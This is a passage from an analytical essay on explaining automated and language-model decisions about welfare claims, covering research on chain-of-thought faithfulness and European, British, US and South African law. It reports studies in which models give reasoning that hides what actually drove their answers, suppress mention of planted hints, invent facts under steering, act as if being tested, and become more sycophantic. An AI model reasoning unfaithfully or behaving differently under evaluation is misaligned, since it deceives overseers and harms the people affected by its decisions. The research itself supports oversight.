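Readers could discover that the Quebec judge's citations were false by looking them up, but it would have been harder to discover that a judgment with accurate citations gave reasons the judge never had. The ban on drafting reasons makes sense for that problem too. Officials who write their own reasons sometimes find that they have no good ones and change the decision. A language model removes this check because it will usually produce reasons for either result.

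Judges have long let clerks draft for them, but a judge normally tells the clerk why the case should come out a certain way, and the clerk can report back that the argument doesn't work. Ms B could get some of the same benefit if she first wrote down her own reason in a line or two, then asked the model to find weaknesses in it and tidy the wording. If she asks the model for reasons first, she may well come to believe they were hers, like the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen.

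### Four conditions for a chain of thought

Decisions are harder to explain when a language model makes them itself, because the office has neither a list of points nor an official to ask. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, which looks like the record the office needs. For Ms A, it might read, "She declared €1,400 for March. Her employer reported €2,800. The guidance is to investigate when the difference exceeds €500, so I should investigate."

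*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions that a language model's written reasoning must meet to be a faithful explanation.

| Condition | What it requires | How the chain of thought for Ms A could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | Someone edits the steps so that the wage figures agree, and the model still recommends an investigation |
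| Causal dependence | The answer results from the written steps | An old note in the file calls Ms A "difficult", and the recommendation follows the note whatever the steps contain |
| Completeness | The steps disclose every critical cause | The wages count, but so does her postcode, which no step mentions |
| Soundness | The steps meet the proper standards, such as logic or the law | The steps compare her pay after tax with her pay before tax |

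Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account of what happens inside a model if it names all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. This is close to the level of detail that Zerilli and colleagues asked of officials.

Soundness fits less well with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. It seems better to leave soundness out of faithfulness, since it tests the justification for a decision and the other conditions test the explanation. If a model recommended an investigation because of Ms A's surname and wrote exactly that, its chain of thought would be faithful even though the decision was unlawful, and the office would badly need to read it.

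The most serious failures occur when something in the prompt influences the answer but the chain of thought gives other reasons for it. In one test that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave older models worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for new questions and wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

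Other failures do less harm. A model may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 cm, then calculate the perimeter with the correct 13 cm without noting the change. A careful reader can see that these steps are inconsistent. Shortcuts are harder to see. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues still consider a chain of thought with hidden shortcuts useful if someone validates it, because it is incomplete but not false.

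They also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. About 22 per cent relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning, for example to diagnose errors or to support a claim that a system was safe. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance did so, but that sample is too small to say much about those fields.

### Planting a hint

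Researchers cannot see every influence on a language model's answer, but they can add one themselves and look for it in the chain of thought. The usual hint test has four steps:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C.
2. They ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, for example a sentence stating that an expert thinks the answer is A.
3. They keep the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option, since the hint made the difference there.
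4. They count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

If the hint changes 40 of 100 answers and 10 of those 40 chains of thought acknowledge it, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. The comparison with the first answer, given without the hint, is essential because, as Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) point out in *Catching rationalization in the act*, a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it would have given the hinted answer anyway.

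The best-known results are from 2025 and are now dated. Chen and colleagues tested two then-new models with six kinds of hint about the answer to a question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so an official who took length as a sign of care would have tended to trust the less complete explanations.

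In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, most of them newer. The models answered 498 questions in a total of 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. A public office therefore has some control over the rate through its choice of model, much as it has control over which scoring program it uses.

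Young also searched for keywords in the chain of thought and the final answer separately. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A final answer may also be a summary that leaves out most of what came before it. Either way, Ms A would receive the final answer. An office that wanted the better evidence would have to store the chain of thought and write its letter from that.

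One kind of hint closely resembles a caseworker's request for reasons after a decision has been made. Researchers insert the hinted option into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then ask for the reasoning. Of the three kinds of hint that Mirtaheri and Belkin tried, this one changed the most answers. Young calls these consistency hints, and models acknowledged them least often, 35.5 per cent of the time. If Ms B gives a model her decision and asks it to explain, she should expect an argument for that decision, with no sign that the model would have argued for the opposite one had she chosen it.

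An office cannot count on the rise from 25 per cent to almost 90 continuing, because the latest models can do more of their work without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post by an Anthropic researcher, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without setting out its reasoning. It adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less suitable for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings concern how much a reader can learn from the text, which is not quite what a hint test measures. But if a model can reach a decision without writing out the steps, the steps it does write are a weaker guide to that decision.

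### Whether hint tests exaggerate

Zaman and Srivastava caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous, but they don't address what is right about the caution. A chain of thought that omits the hint is incomplete, but everything in it may be true. The expert's suggestion could lead a model to consider option A more closely, and the chain of thought might then contain an argument for A that actually determines the answer. An official who followed up a colleague's tip and confirmed it would probably cite the evidence and leave out the tip, and few people would call that a rationalisation.

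The scoring is also unreliable. Researchers must decide what counts as acknowledging a hint, and they use keyword searches or other language models to sort thousands of cases. Young reports that three such methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though the gap between 40 and 90 per cent is far too large to come from scoring alone.

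Hint tests can also understate the problem, because they detect only the influences that researchers have planted, and a chain of thought can mention a hint but misstate how much it affected the answer. Results also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A test that used only one kind would have missed this difference.

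The objection is a good reason not to read a rate of 25 per cent as proof that three-quarters of the chains of thought are fabricated, but it is a much weaker excuse for the same omission in a letter to Ms A. A hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. If she would not have been investigated without a hostile note in her file, she needs to know about the note, even if the rest of the letter is true.

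### Answers that come before the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to look inside the model before it has written any. A language model represents the text it has read as long lists of numbers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) checked whether those numbers already contain the answer. The paper tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four sets of yes/no questions, including one on whether a sentence about sports was plausible and one on whether a conclusion followed from its premises.

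For each model and set, they recorded the internal activity at the last point before the reasoning began. They then averaged these numbers over the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction from a typical "no" towards a typical "yes". Cox and colleagues measured how closely the internal activity for 500 new questions pointed in this direction, and used that to predict the model's final answer to each. They report the accuracy of the prediction as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the five models.

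| Questions | AUC before any reasoning | Gain in correct answers from writing out the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1 percentage point |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | none |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | 9 percentage points |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 10 percentage points |

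On the first two sets, the answer was almost completely predictable before the model wrote anything, and writing out the reasoning hardly improved accuracy. Early prediction was much weaker on the logic questions, which suggests that the models worked out the answer as they wrote. The sports questions fall in between, because early prediction was strong but writing out the reasoning still improved accuracy considerably.

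The direction w could predict a model's answer without influencing it, so Cox and colleagues tested whether changing the model's activity along w would change the answer. While a model was writing, they shifted its internal activity along w, towards the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than an equally large shift in an unrelated direction. In one case, the shift made a model reverse its correct answer about whether a sentence on the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. The model supported its new answer by writing that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Invented facts are the greater danger for an office because the argument built around them is coherent.

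A predictable answer can still change, however. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. But when they inserted misleading reasoning, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. The models did not need the reasoning to reach their answers, but they often changed them when the reasoning pointed to a different one. All five models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the push seldom changed the answer when Cox and colleagues tried it on a model trained specifically for reasoning.

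Mirtaheri and Belkin combined this approach with hint tests. They trained a detector on the internal activity of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, and left out cases where the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Before the model wrote anything, the detector predicted whether the hint would change the answer. It did about as well as another language model, GPT-5-nano, that had read the complete chain of thought. Once the reasoning was finished, the detector did better than GPT-5-nano. The researchers could also recover the hinted option from the internal activity at the start of the reasoning and again near the end, but hardly at all in the middle. The models seem to have written for a while without using the hint, then come back to it when they had to answer.

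An early answer is no worse than a late one if it comes from the right facts. An experienced caseworker may see at a glance that €2,800 is twice €1,400 and write down the argument afterwards. But an argument written afterwards gives no independent assurance about what produced the answer. How much this matters probably depends on what the office asks. Applying a rule with several steps to a file resembles the logic questions, where the reasoning contributed to the answer, while judging whether a claim "looks suspicious" is closer to the questions about acceptable behaviour, where it contributed almost nothing. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests, too, the models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and were much easier to sway on common-sense questions. An office that insists on using a language model should therefore ask it narrow questions.

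### Checking a model's reasons from outside

Barez and colleagues value chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and do not want people to stop using them. But they ask people not to treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, and to report the results of those checks when they rely on one.

The simplest check is again to change the named fact and rerun the decision. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the office has to run each version several times. Suppose a model recommends investigating Ms A in 18 of 20 runs, and every chain of thought cites the wage figures. When the office changes the figures so that they agree, the model still recommends an investigation in 17 of 20 runs. When the office restores the original figures and deletes the two house moves instead, the number falls to 4. The moves are then the main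 cause of the recommendation, even though the chains of thought cite wages. The office can do this test without access to the model's internal activity, but it has to suspect the moves first, and a long file contains hundreds of details that might matter, including the tone of Ms A's letters.

### Training for consistent reasons

Developers could also make this kind of check part of training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers usually judge a model's answers one at a time, although many faults show up only when someone compares several answers. They propose rewarding a model for answers that fit together. In one version, training looks for the settings θ that maximise

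L(θ) + λ E[φ]

Here L measures how well the model does on individual cases, and φ compares a group of related answers. φ can be 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. E[φ] is its average over many groups, and λ determines how much consistency counts. If the model wrote that it would not have recommended investigating Ms A if her wage figures had agreed, the training procedure could run it on a copy of her file in which they do agree. φ would be −1 if the model still recommended an investigation. The formula needs L because a model could otherwise become perfectly consistent by giving every claimant the same answer and the same reason.

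A developer can remove such a contradiction by changing what the model writes about its behaviour or by changing the behaviour to fit the description. Pres and colleagues include both in their proposal and hope that progress on one will help the other. If the model had been counting house moves, changing the description would give Ms A a true reason, while changing the behaviour would give her a different decision. Either change would make the description match the behaviour, so which one is right depends on whether the law allows the benefit office to count moves.

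Training of this kind can also backfire. Pres and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy, the tendency to give people the answer they seem to want, in models built for the purpose. A model also learns only from the comparisons in its training, so it might describe the effect of wages correctly but misdescribe the effect of a caseworker's note if those comparisons didn't include notes.

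### Translating internal activity into text

If the chain of thought leaves out what matters, researchers can try to read the internal activity itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns it into ordinary sentences:

1. They record the internal activity of a language model at one point in a text.
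2. A copy of the model turns these numbers into a written description.
3. Another copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction comes close to the original.

The copy that reconstructs the numbers has only the description to work from, so the description has to carry information about them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training and revealed, for instance, a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. A benefit office would want to know if its model was inferring facts about claimants that nobody had entered in the file.

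Researchers also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without indicating this in its output, and other methods supported the finding. If an office checks a model with sample files and the model treats them as a test, its recommendations may differ from those it makes for real claimants.

A description that allows successful reconstruction may still be false as a reader would understand it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could learn to use a false sentence that still allows the right numbers to be reconstructed. Other tools read out concepts instead of writing sentences, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary evidence in *Circuits Updates* that an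 improved version more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

According to Lindsey's post of December 2026, Anthropic already uses text translations of internal activity in its monitoring of models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Like LIME, such a tool may help analysts look for faults without being good enough to supply the sentence in Ms A's letter. An office that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the model's internal activity. It would need the developer's help or a model with public weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for several such models.

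### Leaving the decision to written rules

An office can avoid most of these difficulties by not letting the language model decide. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and an ordinary program then runs the code to get the answer. The steps are guaranteed to be faithful, because the answer comes from running them. The method fails for open-ended questions that can't be put into code, such as whether a claimant seems honest. But many benefit rules consist of amounts, dates and conditions, which can be.

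For Ms A, the language model could read the payslips and letters and fill in a short list of her declared wages, reported wages and dates of moves. A published rule would then determine whether to list her claim, and the letter to her would state the condition that applied. The model might still copy a figure wrongly or misread a date, but the mistake would be on the list of facts, where Ms A could check it against her payslip.

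## Whether an explanation lets people challenge a decision

Ms A can check a wage figure against her payslip only if someone shows her the figure, and finding a mistake helps her only if the office must then reconsider its decision. Premise 3, that a justification lets people find and challenge mistakes, therefore depends on what the law requires an office to tell her and what it lets her do with that information.

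### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least a sufficient explanation of why it could not. The court enforcing this ruling was unsure what the company had to disclose in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

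According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment of 27 February 2025, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The requirement to describe what was actually applied makes something close to premise 2 law, since a rationalisation describes principles the company did not apply.

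The judgment also affects which explanations an office could send Ms A. The law firm Ropes & Gray quotes the court as ruling out "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a detailed description of every step. Ms A's three-input rule is probably short enough to pass, but a regression with dozens of weights would not be. The court thought it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

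If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved, even if the secret belongs to someone else. A benefit office that bought its program from a vendor therefore cannot refuse access just by citing the vendor's trade secrets.

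This right applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. The CJEU read the first condition broadly in a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to Górski's summary of the judgment, a score itself counts as an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract.

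Ms A's right to an explanation may then depend on how often Ms B investigates flagged claims. If Ms B investigated 195 of the last 200, the office arguably draws strongly on the score. If she dropped half of them, it probably doesn't, and Ms A would have a weaker right because the office was more careful. An investigation may also not affect Ms A significantly enough to give her the right while her payments continue.

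Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. It gives the people affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, with some exceptions, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

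That list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A fraud flag is a borderline case, and so is Ms A's rule, since the Act is not meant to cover rules written entirely by people. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement does not by itself settle when the right to an explanation begins, and a cautious office would act as if it already has.

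European courts have disagreed about how specific an explanation must be. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required only the weights a system uses across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. In the SCHUFA case, the Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, wanted both the general weights and the reasons for the particular result. The 2025 judgment is closer to the Advocate General's view, because a customer can't learn from general weights how a company used her own data.

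### Britain and the United States

British law distinguishes more sharply between automated decisions and decisions people make with automated advice. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards that Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required since 5 February 2026. People can receive information about a significant automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. None of this applies if a person was meaningfully involved, even if the system materially influenced the outcome. Since Ms B makes a real decision about each flag, these safeguards would not cover Ms A.

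Huq argues that an older duty can help in such cases. It requires decision-makers to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock described the duty in a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

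Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. For Ms B, that would include finding out how often similar flags had led to nothing. If her office had never counted them, it could hardly know whether a score of 75 was a reason to suspect anyone.

The duty is not strict. The authority decides how far to inquire, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. Huq cites the administrative lawyer Paul Craig, who questions whether this standard is enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision. That seems right, but the duty governs what Ms B has to know, and Ms A might find out only by going to court.

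The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must give recipients its reasons and let them respond with their own evidence before it stops their benefits. This protection applies when benefits are stopped, so Ms A probably could not use it to challenge the opening of an investigation. Courts have also tolerated secrecy about the program itself. Górski notes that they allowed COMPAS, which produced Eric Loomis's risk score, to remain proprietary because there was a separate rationale for the decision. A benefit office could use Ms B's own note on the file as that separate rationale.

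### Justification, recourse and contestability

The European judgment assumes that an explanation can let someone challenge a decision, and that telling them what would have changed the result is a good way to do so. Huang and Grote test this assumption by separating three purposes that are often confused. They use "justification" more broadly than usual, to mean a defence of using a model on the whole population rather than a defence of one decision.

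| Purpose | Ms A's question | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of the system | Should the office use this program on anyone? | The office shows that the program is reliable, fair and lawful |
| Recourse | What can I change to stay off the list next time? | The office names a change that Ms A can realistically make |
| Contestability | Was it a mistake to flag me, and must the office undo it? | Ms A shows a serious possibility of error |

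Recourse concerns the next decision and takes for granted that the last one was in order, while contestability concerns a past decision that is suspected to be wrong. The office and Ms A can want the same thing when she seeks recourse. When she contests a decision, the office may prefer that she finds no mistake, since one could reduce trust in the office or make it liable.

Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for contestability. Ms A needs only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the flag. Asking the office to "revoke" a decision can also mean asking it to correct a record or run the procedure again. They conclude that a single counterfactual often fails to meet even this standard.

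### When the system counted something it should not have

Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed an automated personality test when he applied for low-skilled service jobs, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. His challenge depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly. If that is false, it is hard to say that the employer rejected him because of the test. If it is true, he still has to show that he scored badly because of his illness and that the illness had no bearing on the work. Reports from earlier jobs could help him show this, but the same counterfactual could be useless to an applicant whose illness had affected their work.

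Huang and Grote point out that the facts that help with a challenge usually differ from those that help with recourse. Advice on recourse has to name something people can change, such as their work experience, while grounds for a challenge often involve things they can't, such as race or age. In another of their examples, Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. A search for the smallest change might return only the year of experience. They argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race too, because no measure of "smallest" is authoritative enough to justify denying him that.

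Checking for discrimination this way can also take a lot of counterfactuals. A nonwhite woman might still be rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but get an interview if she were a white man. To rule this out, an employer would have to test every combination of changes to the forbidden traits. If each trait has one alternative, three traits give seven combinations and ten give 1,023.

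Ms A's house moves put her in a position like Behm's. No rule forbids the office from counting them, so she would have to argue that they stand in for something it is not allowed to hold against her. Suppose she moved twice to escape a violent partner. Only she knows this, but an office that chose its counterfactual for recourse would tell her about the income records instead, because those are easier to correct.

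### When the pattern does not fit the person

A model can be accurate overall and use only acceptable inputs, but still be wrong about someone. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable, as vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. Even if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, he has good reason to think its prediction about him is wrong.

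The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him because it reveals which pattern the model used. But he still needs to know about iron, anaemia and his own disorder to see what is wrong with that pattern. The hospital cannot easily pick the most useful counterfactual for him, because it would have to know where its model makes mistakes, and it would probably have fixed any mistakes it knew about.

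Ms A would find this harder than Yaojun, because the link between house moves and fraud is less obvious than the one between diet and iron. Perhaps the office found that some claimants change address to hide a partner's income. That pattern would not apply to someone the council had moved from one temporary flat to another. But she can make this argument only if the office tells her why it counts moves, and a counterfactual shows only that it does.

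### When the record is wrong

A bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio in the bank's file may be out of date, mistyped, or calculated with the wrong formula. She could spot the error if the bank told her what ratio it would have approved, because she could calculate that hers was already lower. Huang and Grote stress that she would need luck to receive this particular counterfactual, since such errors are mostly random and no search will reliably pick out the entry that is wrong.

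Ms A might receive a counterfactual about the right entry and still not find the mistake. Suppose she earned €1,400 in both February and March and declared each month correctly. Her employer missed the February deadline and reported both months in April. The office's program then booked all €2,800 under March. It compared this with the €1,400 she had declared for March, added 25 points, and put her on the list.

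The office writes, "If your declared and reported earnings had agreed, our system would not have flagged your claim." This is true, and it passes the test for faithfulness, because the score would then have been 50. But it would also be true if Ms A had hidden a second job that paid €1,400. She can learn from the sentence what triggered the flag, but not whether she, her employer or the program made the mistake. She may well conclude that she filled in the form wrongly.

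If she took the sentence as advice, she could declare €2,800 for March to make the records agree. That declaration would be false and might cost her part of her benefit. The figures would then match, so the office would have no reason to look at the case again.

A counterfactual with a number in it would help her more. If the office wrote that it would not have flagged her had her employer reported €1,400 for March, she would see that it thought she had earned more that month than she had. The underlying entry would be better still, because "€2,800, filed on 28 April, for work from 1 February to 31 March" shows that the amount covered two months of work, not just March.

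Huang and Grote similarly recommend asking people whether the data about them are correct and up to date, then rerunning the decision with any corrections. Their claim that this guarantees the discovery of any error is too optimistic, because people overlook things and a list of correct entries will not reveal a wrong formula, which is one of the causes they give for Aisha's refusal. Ms A's employer reported the right total for the right two months, but the program assigned it incorrectly. An office therefore has to show both the entries and how it used them, which is also what the CJEU asks for.

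In all three failures, the model decides alone. Huang and Grote set aside cases where an official makes the final decision, which they say complicates a challenge. An official may misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. If Ms B acted because of an anonymous tip and barely looked at the score, Ms A could disprove everything about the score without overturning the decision, so she also needs to know Ms B's reason.

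### Letting people put their own questions

Huang and Grote propose that affected people choose their own counterfactuals, since no single one is enough. People could change the facts a limited number of times and see what the model would decide. This would make it harder for an office to pick the counterfactual that suits it best, and it would draw on things that only the affected person knows, such as the reason for a house move.

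The invented rule starts every claim at 20 points and lists claims with 70 or more. Ms A might ask four questions and get only "listed" or "not listed" in reply.

| Ms A's question | Answer | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| What if my income records had agreed? | Not listed | The records mattered |
| What if I had moved once instead of twice? | Not listed | The moves mattered too |
| What if my records had agreed but I had moved three times? | Not listed | Three moves alone are not enough |
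| What if my records had agreed but I had moved four times? | Listed | House moves alone can put someone under suspicion |

The last answer gives her information that neither the letter nor a single counterfactual contained, and she could use it to argue her case to an ombudsperson. But none of the four answers would reveal the late filing. The answers can show her what the model would do with a figure of €1,400, but the model has no information about whether that figure is right.

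Under this proposal, someone who gets enough answers can reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of questions, though they would prefer to allow more, and suggest weighing privacy against the stakes of the decision.

Knowing how a model works also helps people present themselves favourably to it, and those who are already well off tend to be better at this. An office with a short, published rule avoids much of this problem, though. It can let people ask as many questions as they like, because the rule is already public. The limit on questions matters most for complex or secret models, which strengthens Rudin's case for avoiding them.

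People may not know what to ask, which is a harder problem. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with headaches whose doctor asks whether anything in their life has changed. The patient has all the facts but doesn't know which are relevant. Behm may not have realised that his diagnosis had anything to do with a personality test. Huang and Grote suggest short public documents about each model, which could list the inputs that count most on average. They also suggest giving people a trained adviser who knows the law, the model and earlier cases.

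Huang and Grote call this adviser a case worker, but the role should not go to someone like Ms B, who would be helping Ms A challenge a decision Ms B had made herself. An independent adviser costs money, and they leave open how much is tolerable. They do not present their scheme as the only way to make decisions contestable. They conclude more firmly that offices should stop treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works by itself.

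### Explanations as a regulatory fiction

Górski would put less effort into improving such explanations and more into giving ordinary people knowledge they can act on. He argues that technical explanations grew out of developers' need to find faults and improve their models. Telling a loan applicant that age contributed 40 per cent to a rejection, or just that an AI system was involved, may satisfy the letter of the law but gives the applicant no argument for challenging the decision. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with transparency rules that has no real effect.

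Górski's argument depends on the distinction between explanation and justification, which he illustrates with expert witnesses. Polish courts rarely depart from an expert's opinion, but a judge may not simply write that the expert has decided the case. He argues that a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to do more than report it.

Górski believes a proper justification states the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and the reasoning that leads from them to the result. He also draws on European guidelines, under which the decision-maker should state the categories of data and why they are pertinent, how it built the profile and why the profile is relevant, and how the profile affected the decision. He thinks existing law requires this if courts read the right to an explanation broadly. He reports that Berlin's data protection authority was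 the first to demand a justification for automated decisions.

His conclusion that people cannot use technical explanations goes further than his evidence. That evidence comes largely from studies in which lawyers saw the raw output of methods such as LIME and SHAP and did not know how to interpret it. These studies provide little evidence about whether people can use a plain sentence such as "neither reason alone would have been enough", which is also a technical explanation. The CJEU's suggestion about variations in the data shows that an explanation can be technical in origin and still give people information they can use.

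A more serious objection is that a justification can be convincing and have nothing to do with how the decision was made. A letter that cited only the legal ground for checking Ms A's earnings would meet Górski's standard, but it would give her no reason to challenge the use of her house moves. Górski wants the justification to be persuasive, and hopes that language models, supported by logical rules, could write it. But a model that can argue for either result would reliably produce persuasive letters, whether or not they reflected how the decision was made.

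However, several items on the European list describe what the decision-maker actually did with the data, so an office that followed the list would give an explanation as well as a justification. Górski's proposal is strongest as a demand for a justification in addition to the true causes. He writes about consumer credit, but the demand is more compelling for a public office than for a bank, because a benefit office needs a legal basis for everything it does to Ms A, while a bank may choose its customers within broad limits.

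A justification can also reveal that an office has misread the law, which no explanation of the model would. The program may apply the misreading perfectly, to accurate data, in every case, so someone has to compare the office's reading with the statute to find the mistake. South African courts have been considering a very large-scale case of this kind.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

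South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults without sufficient means. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants against government databases, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and asks their banks how much money they received. Under the rules of April 2022, people could apply only online, and the bank's answer prevailed if the two checks conflicted. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The income limit fell sharply at the same time, so the checks do not account for the whole drop.

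In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court in Pretoria found both checks unconstitutional. All parties accepted that the databases were unreliable because nobody updated them regularly. People stayed on them after they had stopped working or studying, and SASSA turned them down without checking why their names were there. The government argued that applicants should keep their own details up to date. The judge called this absurd because the databases belonged to the government.

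The bank check treated every deposit as income, so anyone who received more than R624 in a month failed it, even if they were only holding the money for a relative. The judge held that "income" means regular money from work or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money a person is legally entitled to. Under these definitions, the system had been requesting the wrong information from the banks.

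A true explanation would have done little for such an applicant. Suppose SASSA had written, "We would have approved your application if your account had received R624 or less last month." The applicant would have known exactly what went wrong, and might have had a message from the relative to prove it. But the rules let people appeal only on an electronic platform, and barred any evidence they had not provided when they applied, before they could know which deposit or outdated record SASSA would hold against them. Asking people to confirm their data, as Huang and Grote recommend, works only if somebody has to consider their answer.

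The government had reasons for strict checks. The grant costs billions of rand, which makes fraud a risk, and the National Treasury argued that bank accounts were the most reliable evidence of people's means. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but found that these checks served to keep eligible people out and spending down. The government had budgeted for 10.5 million people, though it estimated that about 18.3 million were eligible.

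None of the court's twenty orders requires SASSA to give people better reasons. The two organisations that brought the case challenged the system's rules, so the dispute was about what Huang and Grote call its justification. This moved the burden of proof from individual applicants, who would have had to show that the system was wrong about them, to the government, which had to show that the system was reasonable. Twala relied on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that an agency must explain why it chose a policy and what alternatives it considered, and he repeatedly found that the government had offered no such explanation. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley interprets the judgment as a call for caution and monitoring, and adds that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

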